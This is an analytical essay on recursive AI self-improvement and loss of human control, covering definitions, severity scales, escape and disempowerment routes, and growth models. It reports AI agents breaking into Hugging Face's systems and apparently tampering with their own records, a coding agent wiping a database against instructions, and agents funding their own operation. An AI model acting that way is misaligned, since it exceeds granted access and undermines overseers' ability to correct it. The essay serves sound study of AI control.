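# Loss of human control over self-improving AI, and the case for keeping control at every level

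## The argument and its terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, already use those models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Some researchers, including several at these companies, fear that recursive self-improvement could produce systems too capable for people to correct or stop. They argue that people must keep control of AI systems throughout development, because they may be unable to regain it later. Critics doubt that the process can go very far, that a capable system would resist correction, or that any of this will happen soon.

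### How developers build a model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts a little at a time until the model does well at its training task. Staff first collect text, code and images and filter out what they do not want. In pretraining, the model learns to predict this data piece by piece. In later training, it practises tasks and receives a reward for good results, a method called reinforcement learning. When the aim is good behaviour, another AI model usually does the grading, according to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the product as "grown more than designed". Repeating one simple step on an enormous amount of computing hardware (compute) produces a system whose overall working nobody can fully describe.

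Testing matters so much because nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will do. Staff give it trial tasks and watch how it behaves. If the results satisfy them, the company releases the model. Employees have usually been working with it before then, and this internal use is when a new system first gets real tasks and real access.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Somebody makes choices in each phase, most of them small. A few are expensive or hard to undo, such as starting a large training run, using a new model internally, releasing it, or loosening its monitoring. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that people still made those decisions as of November 2026,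 mainly chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees.

The effects of handing work to AI systems depend on which part they take over. Pistillo and colleagues separate carrying out the work, reviewing it, and making the decisions. When AI systems carry out the work, people lose sight of the method. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by mid-2026 the company's engineers supplied the goal and could leave the method to the model. Once AI systems also review the work, people see only the cases the reviewing system passes to them, so their knowledge of one system depends on another. If AI systems choose the research questions, people may no longer know which goals the research serves.

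Requiring final human approval does not necessarily restore lost human control. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the person giving approval to a judge who must decide on bail and sees an opaque "high-risk" label. Experienced judges already tend to defer to such simple systems on familiar questions. Overruling a superhuman AI system that vouches for an even more capable one would be harder still.

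### The terms

Developers disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to the Associated Press article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some mean any contribution by AI to improving models, while others mean only a fully autonomous process. The first is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

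*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that self-improvement can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), people, automated tests and machines, as well as through a single program rewriting its own code. It also cautions that a growing AI share of the work does not prove that self-improvement is under way, because the gains of each cycle must add to the capacity for making further gains. A successor is therefore the next system in such a chain, whether the previous system did all or only part of the building.

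Self-improvement could result in an intelligence explosion and could end in superintelligence, but it could also occur without leading to either. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.

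Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is a mismatch between what the system pursues and what they intend. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to do what someone has set it to do, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or its surroundings unfamiliar. Value alignment is harder to check because training can cover only some situations. In mid-2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to one limit, in that they did not try to deceive people into giving them access, but crossed others that the same principles should have covered.

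Oversight is people's ability to see and understand what an AI system is doing. Control is their ability to direct, correct or stop it. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) quotes, includes oversight in its definition of control, which is the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. In an incident at OpenAI, oversight worked well but control came late. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run ended only two and a half hours after that.

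Control in turn depends on people being able to see what is happening, because they cannot correct problems they don't know about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control as a loop that includes sensing, so an AI system that gives people a poor picture of events weakens their control even if it gains none itself. The paper also treats control as a matter of degree. In this argument, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, though there are lesser degrees.

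The hardest part of the problem is what researchers call scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports some progress in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading developer using such methods in production. Its survey also found no literature on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated research produces.

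### From Good's paper to 2026

The worry that people could lose control of AI is nearly as old as the computer. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species should feel humbled.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this proviso,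 including the one in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, but Bostrom's book keeps it in a passage excerpted on Bookmate.

Good also wrote that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. But his proviso makes the benefit depend on keeping the machine under control, and it relies on the machine to explain how. OpenAI has a similar hope that automated researchers will help solve alignment. Conitzer objects that if people hand over all of that work, building the automated alignment researcher is the last alignment work they do, and they have to get it right without its help.

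The idea became more precise in the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, reserved the term for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, rather than its skill at some task. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the change beneficial. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the strictest mathematical form of the concept. Today's developers try a change, measure the results and keep what seems to work, without any comparable guarantee.

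Bostrom's book then made control the central question. He argued that very different goals could all give a machine reason to preserve itself. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell traced the difficulty to the habit of giving machines fixed objectives, which people rarely manage to state completely. His remedy is a machine that is uncertain about the true objective and therefore defers to people. Russell was brief and rather gloomy about self-improvement, writing that researchers could barely analyse simple decision-making systems, let alone machines able to design their successors.

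By 2026 developers were openly pursuing recursive self-improvement. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI was steering its research towards it, in the belief that a company could not otherwise stay at the frontier. Elon Musk had said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in the making of xAI's Grok models, and that full automation would come no later than 2027. Conitzer lists four start-ups in the field, including one called Recursive. But Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable and that the world should have the option of a slowdown. Pachocki, in the same essay, declines to call a great acceleration the right collective choice.

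### The argument in four premises

Different authors put the case in different ways, but most versions come down to this:

1. AI systems will do most of the work of building their successors.
2. This can raise AI capability faster than oversight improves.
3. A misaligned system far more capable than people could resist correction, and succeed.
4. Such a lapse may be irreversible, and may pass to the system's successors.

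Therefore people must keep control at every level while the systems are still in development.

The first premise is a forecast. Chan and colleagues, whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI systems are on track to do most of this work within a few years. Their judgement about which problems are worth pursuing remains in doubt. Anthropic concedes that its models are weak at this, but argues that most progress comes from patient trial and error, which they do well. In a small demonstration by Conitzer, a publicly available AI system trained a small language model from scratch after one short request. After a second request, it tried various improvements, apparently with some success. The resulting model was poor because the system had little compute to work with. The exercise shows that AI can carry out many of the steps,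 but not whether it can produce something better than itself.

The second premise is that capability can outrun oversight, which can happen in two ways. First, progress can accelerate as better systems do better research, which yields better systems. Second, oversight may shrink while capability grows at its ordinary pace because, Chan and colleagues argue, people who withdraw from the work lose both the chances to spot faults and the expertise to fix them. Pistillo and colleagues also say that the danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion. The best reply is that AI can automate safety research too. That is consistent with the premise that capability can pull ahead, and Pachocki, who favours using AI for alignment research, warns that progress on alignment may not keep up.

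The third premise requires that a system be both inclined to resist correction and able to do so successfully. An aligned superintelligence would not resist, and a weak misaligned system would fail. In the Hugging Face incident, agents acted outside their intended scope and, according to Chan and colleagues, tried to tamper with their own records, but the incident does not show that people were unable to stop them. The argument works if developers cannot tell whether future systems are aligned, even without proof that those systems will be misaligned. Pistillo and colleagues hold that no company can now guarantee the alignment of its agents.

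The fourth premise moves the argument from repair to prevention. Developers usually fix faults as they find them, but this fails if the faulty system can block the fix or has already shaped the training and tests of the next one. Anthropic writes that the rare misalignment in its present models could compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control".

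The argument also has an unstated premise, that keeping control is worth the real drawbacks of doing so. Pachocki's strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is defence against other people's AI, and Anthropic warns that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. Supporters reply that most delays can be made up for later, whereas a permanent loss of control cannot. That seems right, but it supports keeping control much more clearly than it supports any particular way of doing so. A badly designed restraint might reduce control at one level to protect it at another.

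### What "every level" means

The phrase has three meanings, and a developer could satisfy one while failing another.

The first level is each generation of AI systems. Suppose a company understands its current model well and can correct it. If that model then trains the next one, and nobody checks the result independently, the company's control of the current model is little evidence that it can control the next one.

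A level can also be a stage of development: data, training, testing, internal use or release. Control over the release decision is not enough if people have lost control of the earlier stages. An executive may have sole authority over release but still base the decision on tests that an AI system wrote, ran and summarised. Internal use matters particularly because companies use their most capable systems internally first, with access to the tools that make their successors. A rule that takes effect only at release is too late to cover that use.

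Finally, authority has three tiers: the developer, the state, and agreements between states. A chief executive can stop the company's own training run but not a rival's. A government can order a halt only if it knows about the work, much of which takes place out of its view. Pachocki wants compulsory safety standards enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. An order to stop from any of them has no effect if the developer's own staff can no longer carry it out.

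### The argument without a date

None of the four premises includes a date. Good set out the core of the reasoning in 1965, when no machine could do what they describe. Someone may accept all four today and still expect self-improvement to stall for decades for lack of electricity, chips or some necessary idea. Anthropic treats a stall as possible though unlikely, and Conitzer allows that the process may fizzle out after producing somewhat better AI. Someone else may just as consistently expect automated research very soon but reject the third premise, because they think the resulting systems will accept correction.

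Timing affects the second premise, because whether capability outruns oversight depends on how good oversight is by then. An extra twenty years of research might close the gap. A distant date therefore weakens the argument somewhat without refuting it, and strengthens the case for using the time to improve oversight. A near date adds urgency, but it requires separate evidence about how much of the work of improving AI is now done by AI systems and how quickly each round of improvement contributes to the next.

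## Degrees and kinds of lost control

Whether a loss of control may be irreversible depends heavily on what counts as one. The loosest definitions now in use include failures that people have already corrected many times, while the strictest cover only an event that has never happened and would leave nobody to correct it. Most of the serious disagreement is about the wide range of cases in between.

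### Three definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether a disaster counted if people could recover from it at enormous expense. The 2026 definition includes such disasters.

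*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, with contributors from 13 countries. It keeps the older phrase "no clear path", but counts both active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, and passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too much. The International Report's chapter covers only the active kind.

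The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission invites AI companies to sign, requires signatories to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. The Code defines this as the risk from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", regardless of how hard it would be to regain that ability. Read literally, this broad definition covers two incidents mentioned by Stix and colleagues, in which users could not reliably direct an AI system. An AI coding system wiped a database after instructions to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

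Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such mishaps, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and such risks must significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Their reading seems better. It also means that the Code sorts cases mainly by severity, while the other two definitions sort them mainly by reversibility.

An event can meet one of these definitions but not the other. If an AI program copied itself onto neglected servers around the world and then did very little, and nobody could find all the copies, the Singapore definition would apply because there would be no clear path to regaining control. The Code's definition probably wouldn't, because the effect on the market would be negligible. If an AI system disrupted payments across Europe for a day before engineers shut it off, the Code's definition might well apply, but the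 Singapore definition wouldn't, because the engineers had an obvious path to regaining control.

A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, defines loss of control more loosely than any of these. It covers a system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. The argument that self-improving AI may cause a permanent loss of control depends on one of the stricter definitions, so a case that meets only the senators' definition is not evidence for that claim.

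### Apollo's scale of severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues proposed replacing the single term with three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their main example is human extinction.

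To see what researchers usually have in mind, they reviewed 130 works and kept the passages that gave a chain of events, or a detailed argument, leading to some outcome. Forty of these fitted at least one of four definitions: the Code's, the senators', and the 2025 versions of the other two. They dropped every scenario whose outcome was too vague for them to estimate its cost, which left twelve. For six of these they found an existing cost estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the rest they made their own rough calculations.

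They wanted to place each scenario on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set going. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

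A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion, the figure for extinction, scores 100. Eight of the twelve scenarios were bounded losses, including engineered pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure. In one, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of infrastructure, and hospitals and ports nearly stop working until people take the machines offline. The other four were extinctions, and none of the twelve was a deviation.

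An economic threshold separates deviation from bounded loss. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government exercise, the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. They could have chosen a lower threshold, since the same exercise used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The choice makes no difference for the twelve scenarios, the least costly of which would cost about $30 billion, but the threshold excludes nearly all actual incidents from bounded loss.

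Stix and colleagues infer from the empty region below the line that "loss of control" does not refer to small events. By that standard, the database wipe is a deviation, and officials who call it a loss of control are raising a false alarm. The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is rather weak. People who write about future catastrophes have little reason to describe small failures, and 28 of the 40 scenarios were excluded for lack of detail. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also favour extinction scenarios, because the harm is comparatively easy to calculate.

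A bigger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on a diagonal, and the chart cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or one that is permanent but has little economic cost. They consider severity and persistence roughly equivalent for these twelve cases, and invite others to find better measures. But if people permanently lost their influence over a world that stayed rich, the economic cost might be zero. Stix and colleagues exclude this kind of disempowerment as too uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) handles it better because it bases its scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It notes that an irrecoverable loss could leave humanity marginalised rather than extinct.

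### What a controller needs

None of these definitions explains what control consists of. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* tries to do so using cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves and each other. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and gives four conditions for it.

A research team that uses an AI agent to run its experiments must be able to set goals for the work and change them later. It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which might consist of logs that show what the agent is doing, someone who judges whether it should continue, and a way to pause it.

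Besides the loop, control requires what cyberneticians call requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to respond to whatever gets in the way. If the agent starts a thousand jobs an hour and the team can review only ten, the team will lose control even if every part of the loop works perfectly. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. The team wants a better model, but an agent that pursues only a higher test score may not produce one.

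*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) classifies failures by where the control loop breaks. A controller may do the wrong thing despite good information, or because of bad information. The right command may never reach the system, or it may arrive and the system may not respond as expected. Only this last failure resembles an AI system resisting its operators, and even it can have more ordinary causes, such as a disturbance nobody had modelled.

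On the cybernetic account, control also depends on the observer and the level considered. A team may lose control of one experiment while its company keeps control of the project, and the company may fully control something its neighbours can do nothing about.

The account's weakness is its breadth. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* accepts that, by its definition, people have faced possible losses of control for a long time and from AI far below superintelligence. Even ordinary mismanagement in an office can meet the definition, so it is not much use for deciding when to sound an alarm, though it is more useful for working out what went wrong and what to repair.

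### Escape, drift and handover

Control can go in at least three ways, and they call for different evidence.

The most familiar kind is sudden escape, in which an AI system breaks free of its operators' control and they cannot stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for this. The system must have capabilities that could undermine control, it must have a tendency to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity, for instance with internet access or permission to move money. If developers could reliably remove any one of these conditions, escape would not happen, but they would have to keep checking that the condition had not returned.

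Gradual disempowerment has no such checklist. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want because of the incentives acting on them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* quotes their description of the result, in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". For example, even if every AI system involved did what its owner asked, a government that raised most of its revenue from AI-run companies would depend less on the goodwill of its working citizens, and might in time pay them less attention.

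Dependence alone may not amount to a loss of control, since people already depend on electricity and nobody calls that a loss of control. If dependence on AI is different, it is because AI systems also take over decisions, eventually including decisions about whether to keep relying on them. It would be hard to say when the loss had occurred. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes gradual emergence as more likely than an instant break, and Stix and colleagues warn of a "creeping problem" whose starting point nobody can identify, although their own scale leaves out disempowerment.

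People may also hand over control deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* counts decisions to release highly autonomous agents as examples, and cites the projects Conway and Moltbook as signs of what existing agents can do, including earning cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. The International Report mentions people who might direct an AI system to undermine human control out of malice, or because they believe less human control would be good. Some might have ethical reasons for wanting to free AI systems from restrictions.

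This counts as a loss even though the person who releases the agent gets what they wanted, because everyone else loses control without being asked. Whether anyone can revoke the decision matters more than whether someone intended it, because a handover that people can take back is ordinary delegation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes to Nyholm a more basic objection, that control over others is not always good, so some forms of control over AI might not be either. Vacek replied that people should have limited but considerable control. Neither position supports letting one person decide for everyone.

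The three routes can make each other more likely. An organisation that has gradually come to depend on its AI systems will already have given them much of the access and permission that a sudden escape would require.

### Three cases

An official who decides benefit claims might approve whatever the AI system recommends. The official is free to refuse, so control is easy to regain and the case falls outside the International Report's definition. It also falls outside the Code's, because the department can still redirect the system or turn it off. On Apollo's scale, it is at most a deviation unless the errors cost more than a billion dollars.

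It is harder to tell whether the Singapore definition applies. It covers control that people cede passively, but the department has a clear path back as long as someone there can still judge a claim unaided. If the department has dismissed or retrained all those people, the path gets much longer. Under the cybernetic account, control has already failed at the official's desk, since the official no longer decides anything and the loop there is open. The department above may still be in control if it samples the decisions and acts on what it finds. A signature on every file is therefore poor evidence of control, and the department's own expertise is much better evidence.

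The second case is a firm that could switch its AI off but cannot afford to. Suppose it has closed the departments that the system replaced, and a week without the system would bankrupt it. This seems to fit the International Report's phrase "extremely costly". But the system must also operate outside anyone's control, and that condition isn't met while the firm can still correct the system as it runs. If the system does something unwelcome that the firm cannot correct, and the firm tolerates it because switching the system off would be ruinous, then both conditions are met, although the Report would presumably class the case as passive and deal with it elsewhere.

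The firm can still shut the model down, so on a literal reading of the Code it has not lost control. That looks like a weakness in the definition, because a switch that nobody will ever press gives very little control. In cybernetic terms, the firm has too little variety, because its only response to any problem is a shutdown, which defeats its other goals. The remedy is to have more responses, such as a second supplier or staff who can run a reduced service by hand.

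The definitions also do not specify who must bear the extreme cost. A single bankruptcy is catastrophic for the firm but falls far below Apollo's threshold. If a shutdown would bankrupt every large bank, no government could order one lightly, and the loss of control would extend from the firms to the state.

The third case is the real break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. It ended when people intervened. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own infrastructure, and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets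 and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models.

This was not a loss of control under the International Report or the Singapore Consensus, because people regained control without extreme cost. It meets the Code's definition on a literal reading, since OpenAI could not reliably direct its models during those days, but the known damage hardly amounts to a significant effect on the EU market. It would easily meet the senators' definition. On Apollo's scale it is a deviation, unless losses near $1.4 billion come to light.

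The cybernetic account gives the most informative answer. The models pursued a test result too narrowly to fit what OpenAI wanted from the test, and OpenAI may also have failed at sensing, that is, at noticing what the models were doing. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. But Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company did not notice the hack, and Platformer reports a delay of several days. OpenAI lost control of the test and Hugging Face lost control of part of its infrastructure, but both companies kept the power to end the episode.

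People who worry about loss of control saw the hack as a warning come true. Fortune (2026) connected it with years of warnings from safety researchers, and Platformer wrote that OpenAI had lost control of its models. OpenAI concluded more narrowly that safety and security must keep pace with capability.

Critics disagree about whether OpenAI exaggerated the incident or played it down. Some of Platformer's readers took the story for a sales pitch by a company with a powerful product, which Platformer called ridiculous because law enforcement had become involved. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who also called OpenAI's announcement a masterclass in marketing, but because, in her view, it made the incident sound less serious than it was.

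A more substantial criticism is that OpenAI was at fault. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some experts thought the company was wrongly blaming the technology, and Lawfare noted that OpenAI's disclosure describes neither negligence nor a badly configured test environment. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* said that the attack was conspicuous and that someone should have stopped it. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

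The critics are probably right that better containment and monitoring would have prevented or shortened the episode, so it is weak evidence that AI systems can defeat competent defenders. But negligence is an ordinary way to lose control, and it does not explain why the models went so far beyond the test. The incident supports the modest claims that capable models will sometimes take access nobody gave them and that a leading developer may be slow to stop them. It gives little support to the claim that such a loss of control would be permanent.

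The episode also shows why rules that take effect only at release come too late, since OpenAI describes one of the models as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

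## Self-improvement as a feedback loop

OpenAI and outside investigators took several weeks to work out what had happened in the Hugging Face break-in. If AI progress ran ten times faster than it does now, a year's worth of progress at today's pace could happen in about that long. Whether progress can speed up that much depends on a feedback loop that economists have begun to model, mostly with poor data.

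### The mechanism

Chan and colleagues divide the loop into two parts. AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. The better systems enlarge the workforce again, because each one works faster or better, or because the developer can run more copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning data, algorithms and code, because a developer can put an improved model to work almost immediately, while improved chips can't be made until factories are built, which takes years.

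Engineers have long used computers to design better chips for the next computers, but people still did much of the work, so better tools sped up only part of it. As AI systems take over more of the research, each software improvement speeds up a larger share of the process. Chan and colleagues also suggest the reverse case, in which AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

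Chan and colleagues estimated how large an automated workforce could be by dividing the amount of text a developer's computers can generate in a day by the amount an AI system generates while doing a day's research. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The result is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate allows for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

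The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would need no more compute to run than today's systems. It also assumes that the company uses all of its compute for running models on research, although customers use much of it. Even if only a tenth went to research, the low estimate would still be 200,000 researchers.

A more serious doubt is whether a large number of researchers can make up for lower quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard economic model treats enough first-year computer science students as a substitute for Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe. Twenty million automated researchers would matter a great deal if each were as good as a leading human expert, but perhaps little if all were mediocre.

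### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the effective amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra progress comes from extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, they make progress less than twice as fast, because they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

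While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, E depends on A. Suppose an improvement halves the compute needed to run a model. The developer can then run twice as many copies, so doubling A doubles E. Other improvements make training more efficient, which gives the developer a more capable model instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion here too, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant, and putting this into the equation gives:

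dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth, c × A^(λ−β). As the software improves, this rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate when r is exactly 1, and gradually slows when r is below 1. The value of r is also the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. When r is above 1, each doubling of research improves the software enough that the next doubling takes less time.

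Their worked example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The growth rate then rises with A^0.39, so each doubling of software quality takes only 76% as long as the one before. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is roughly how long software improvements now need to double the efficiency of training. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. For simplicity they add up nine:

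4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

If instead λ = 0.7 and β = 1, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings take almost nine years.

| λ and β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 and 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | about 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | the same | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
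| 0.7 and 1 | 0.7 | 23% longer | 2 years | 8.9 years |

The software ends up 512 times better in all three cases. Even with r = 0.7, where growth slows, it would improve a great deal within a decade, but people would have far more time to examine each new system.

The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace of research, whereas economists normally assume that it less than doubles the pace. Tadepalli does not allow λ above 1. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times faster. The time could also be shorter, because the example starts from today's pace, and the sudden arrival of millions of automated researchers might raise that pace at once. The example shows how acceleration compounds, but its date is not reliable enough to plan around.

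### Diminishing returns

The equation already accounts for one friction, that ideas become harder to find. In farming, computer hardware and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because people find the easiest improvements first. AI research has used up some easy gains too. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which developers can do only once.

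Chan and colleagues take their values of r from the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared the number of published papers in three branches of AI with the progress of software in each. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. But the 90% intervals are wide:

- 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision
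- 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning
- 1.07 to 3.21 for language models

Two of the three extend well below 1, so these estimates make acceleration plausible but far from certain. Tadepalli's comparison of published figures includes a separate estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

Papers are also a poor measure of research. Language models rely on a design feature called residual connections, which owes much to work in computer vision, so counting only papers about language misses some of the effort behind them. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute. Their figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. They think the true value may be higher, because this method ignores academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than company research.

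Chan and colleagues mention a bias in the opposite direction. Compute grew very quickly during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from the extra compute or from ideas that work only at large scale. This bias seems the more important of the two, because the question is what would happen if AI labour grew quickly and compute did not.

### Compute for experiments

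A company with ten thousand promising ideas still needs chips to test them. If AI systems multiply the ideas while the number of chips stays the same, the extra ideas may have to wait to be tested.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, research labour can make up for scarce compute, for instance because researchers choose their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, additional labour eventually achieves almost nothing without additional compute. In that case, software alone could cause an explosion only if research made new ideas so much easier to find that a fixed team of human researchers could cause one too. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

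Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that compute and researchers are fairly interchangeable, with an estimated σ of 2.58. But the largest models were growing at the same time, so testing an idea at full scale took more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-full-scale experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, they got σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

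The same 27 observations thus suggest either that compute is no great obstacle or that it is a nearly complete one, depending on how large an experiment has to be. More efficient algorithms don't remove the problem in the second case, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but raise the standard of the largest models by the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

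Ho and Whitfill consider a case between these extremes in their appendix. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of spending on research. If labour and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function (σ = 1), the simplest form economists use, then increasing labour alone delivers only a third of the benefit, and every estimate of r must be divided by three. Even the highest, 1.9, falls to about 0.6, so a fairly ordinary assumption about compute is enough to turn acceleration into slowdown. Chan and colleagues rely on this work for their values of r but leave the adjustment out of their example. This is a large omission, though they do say the example holds only if no other bottleneck emerges.

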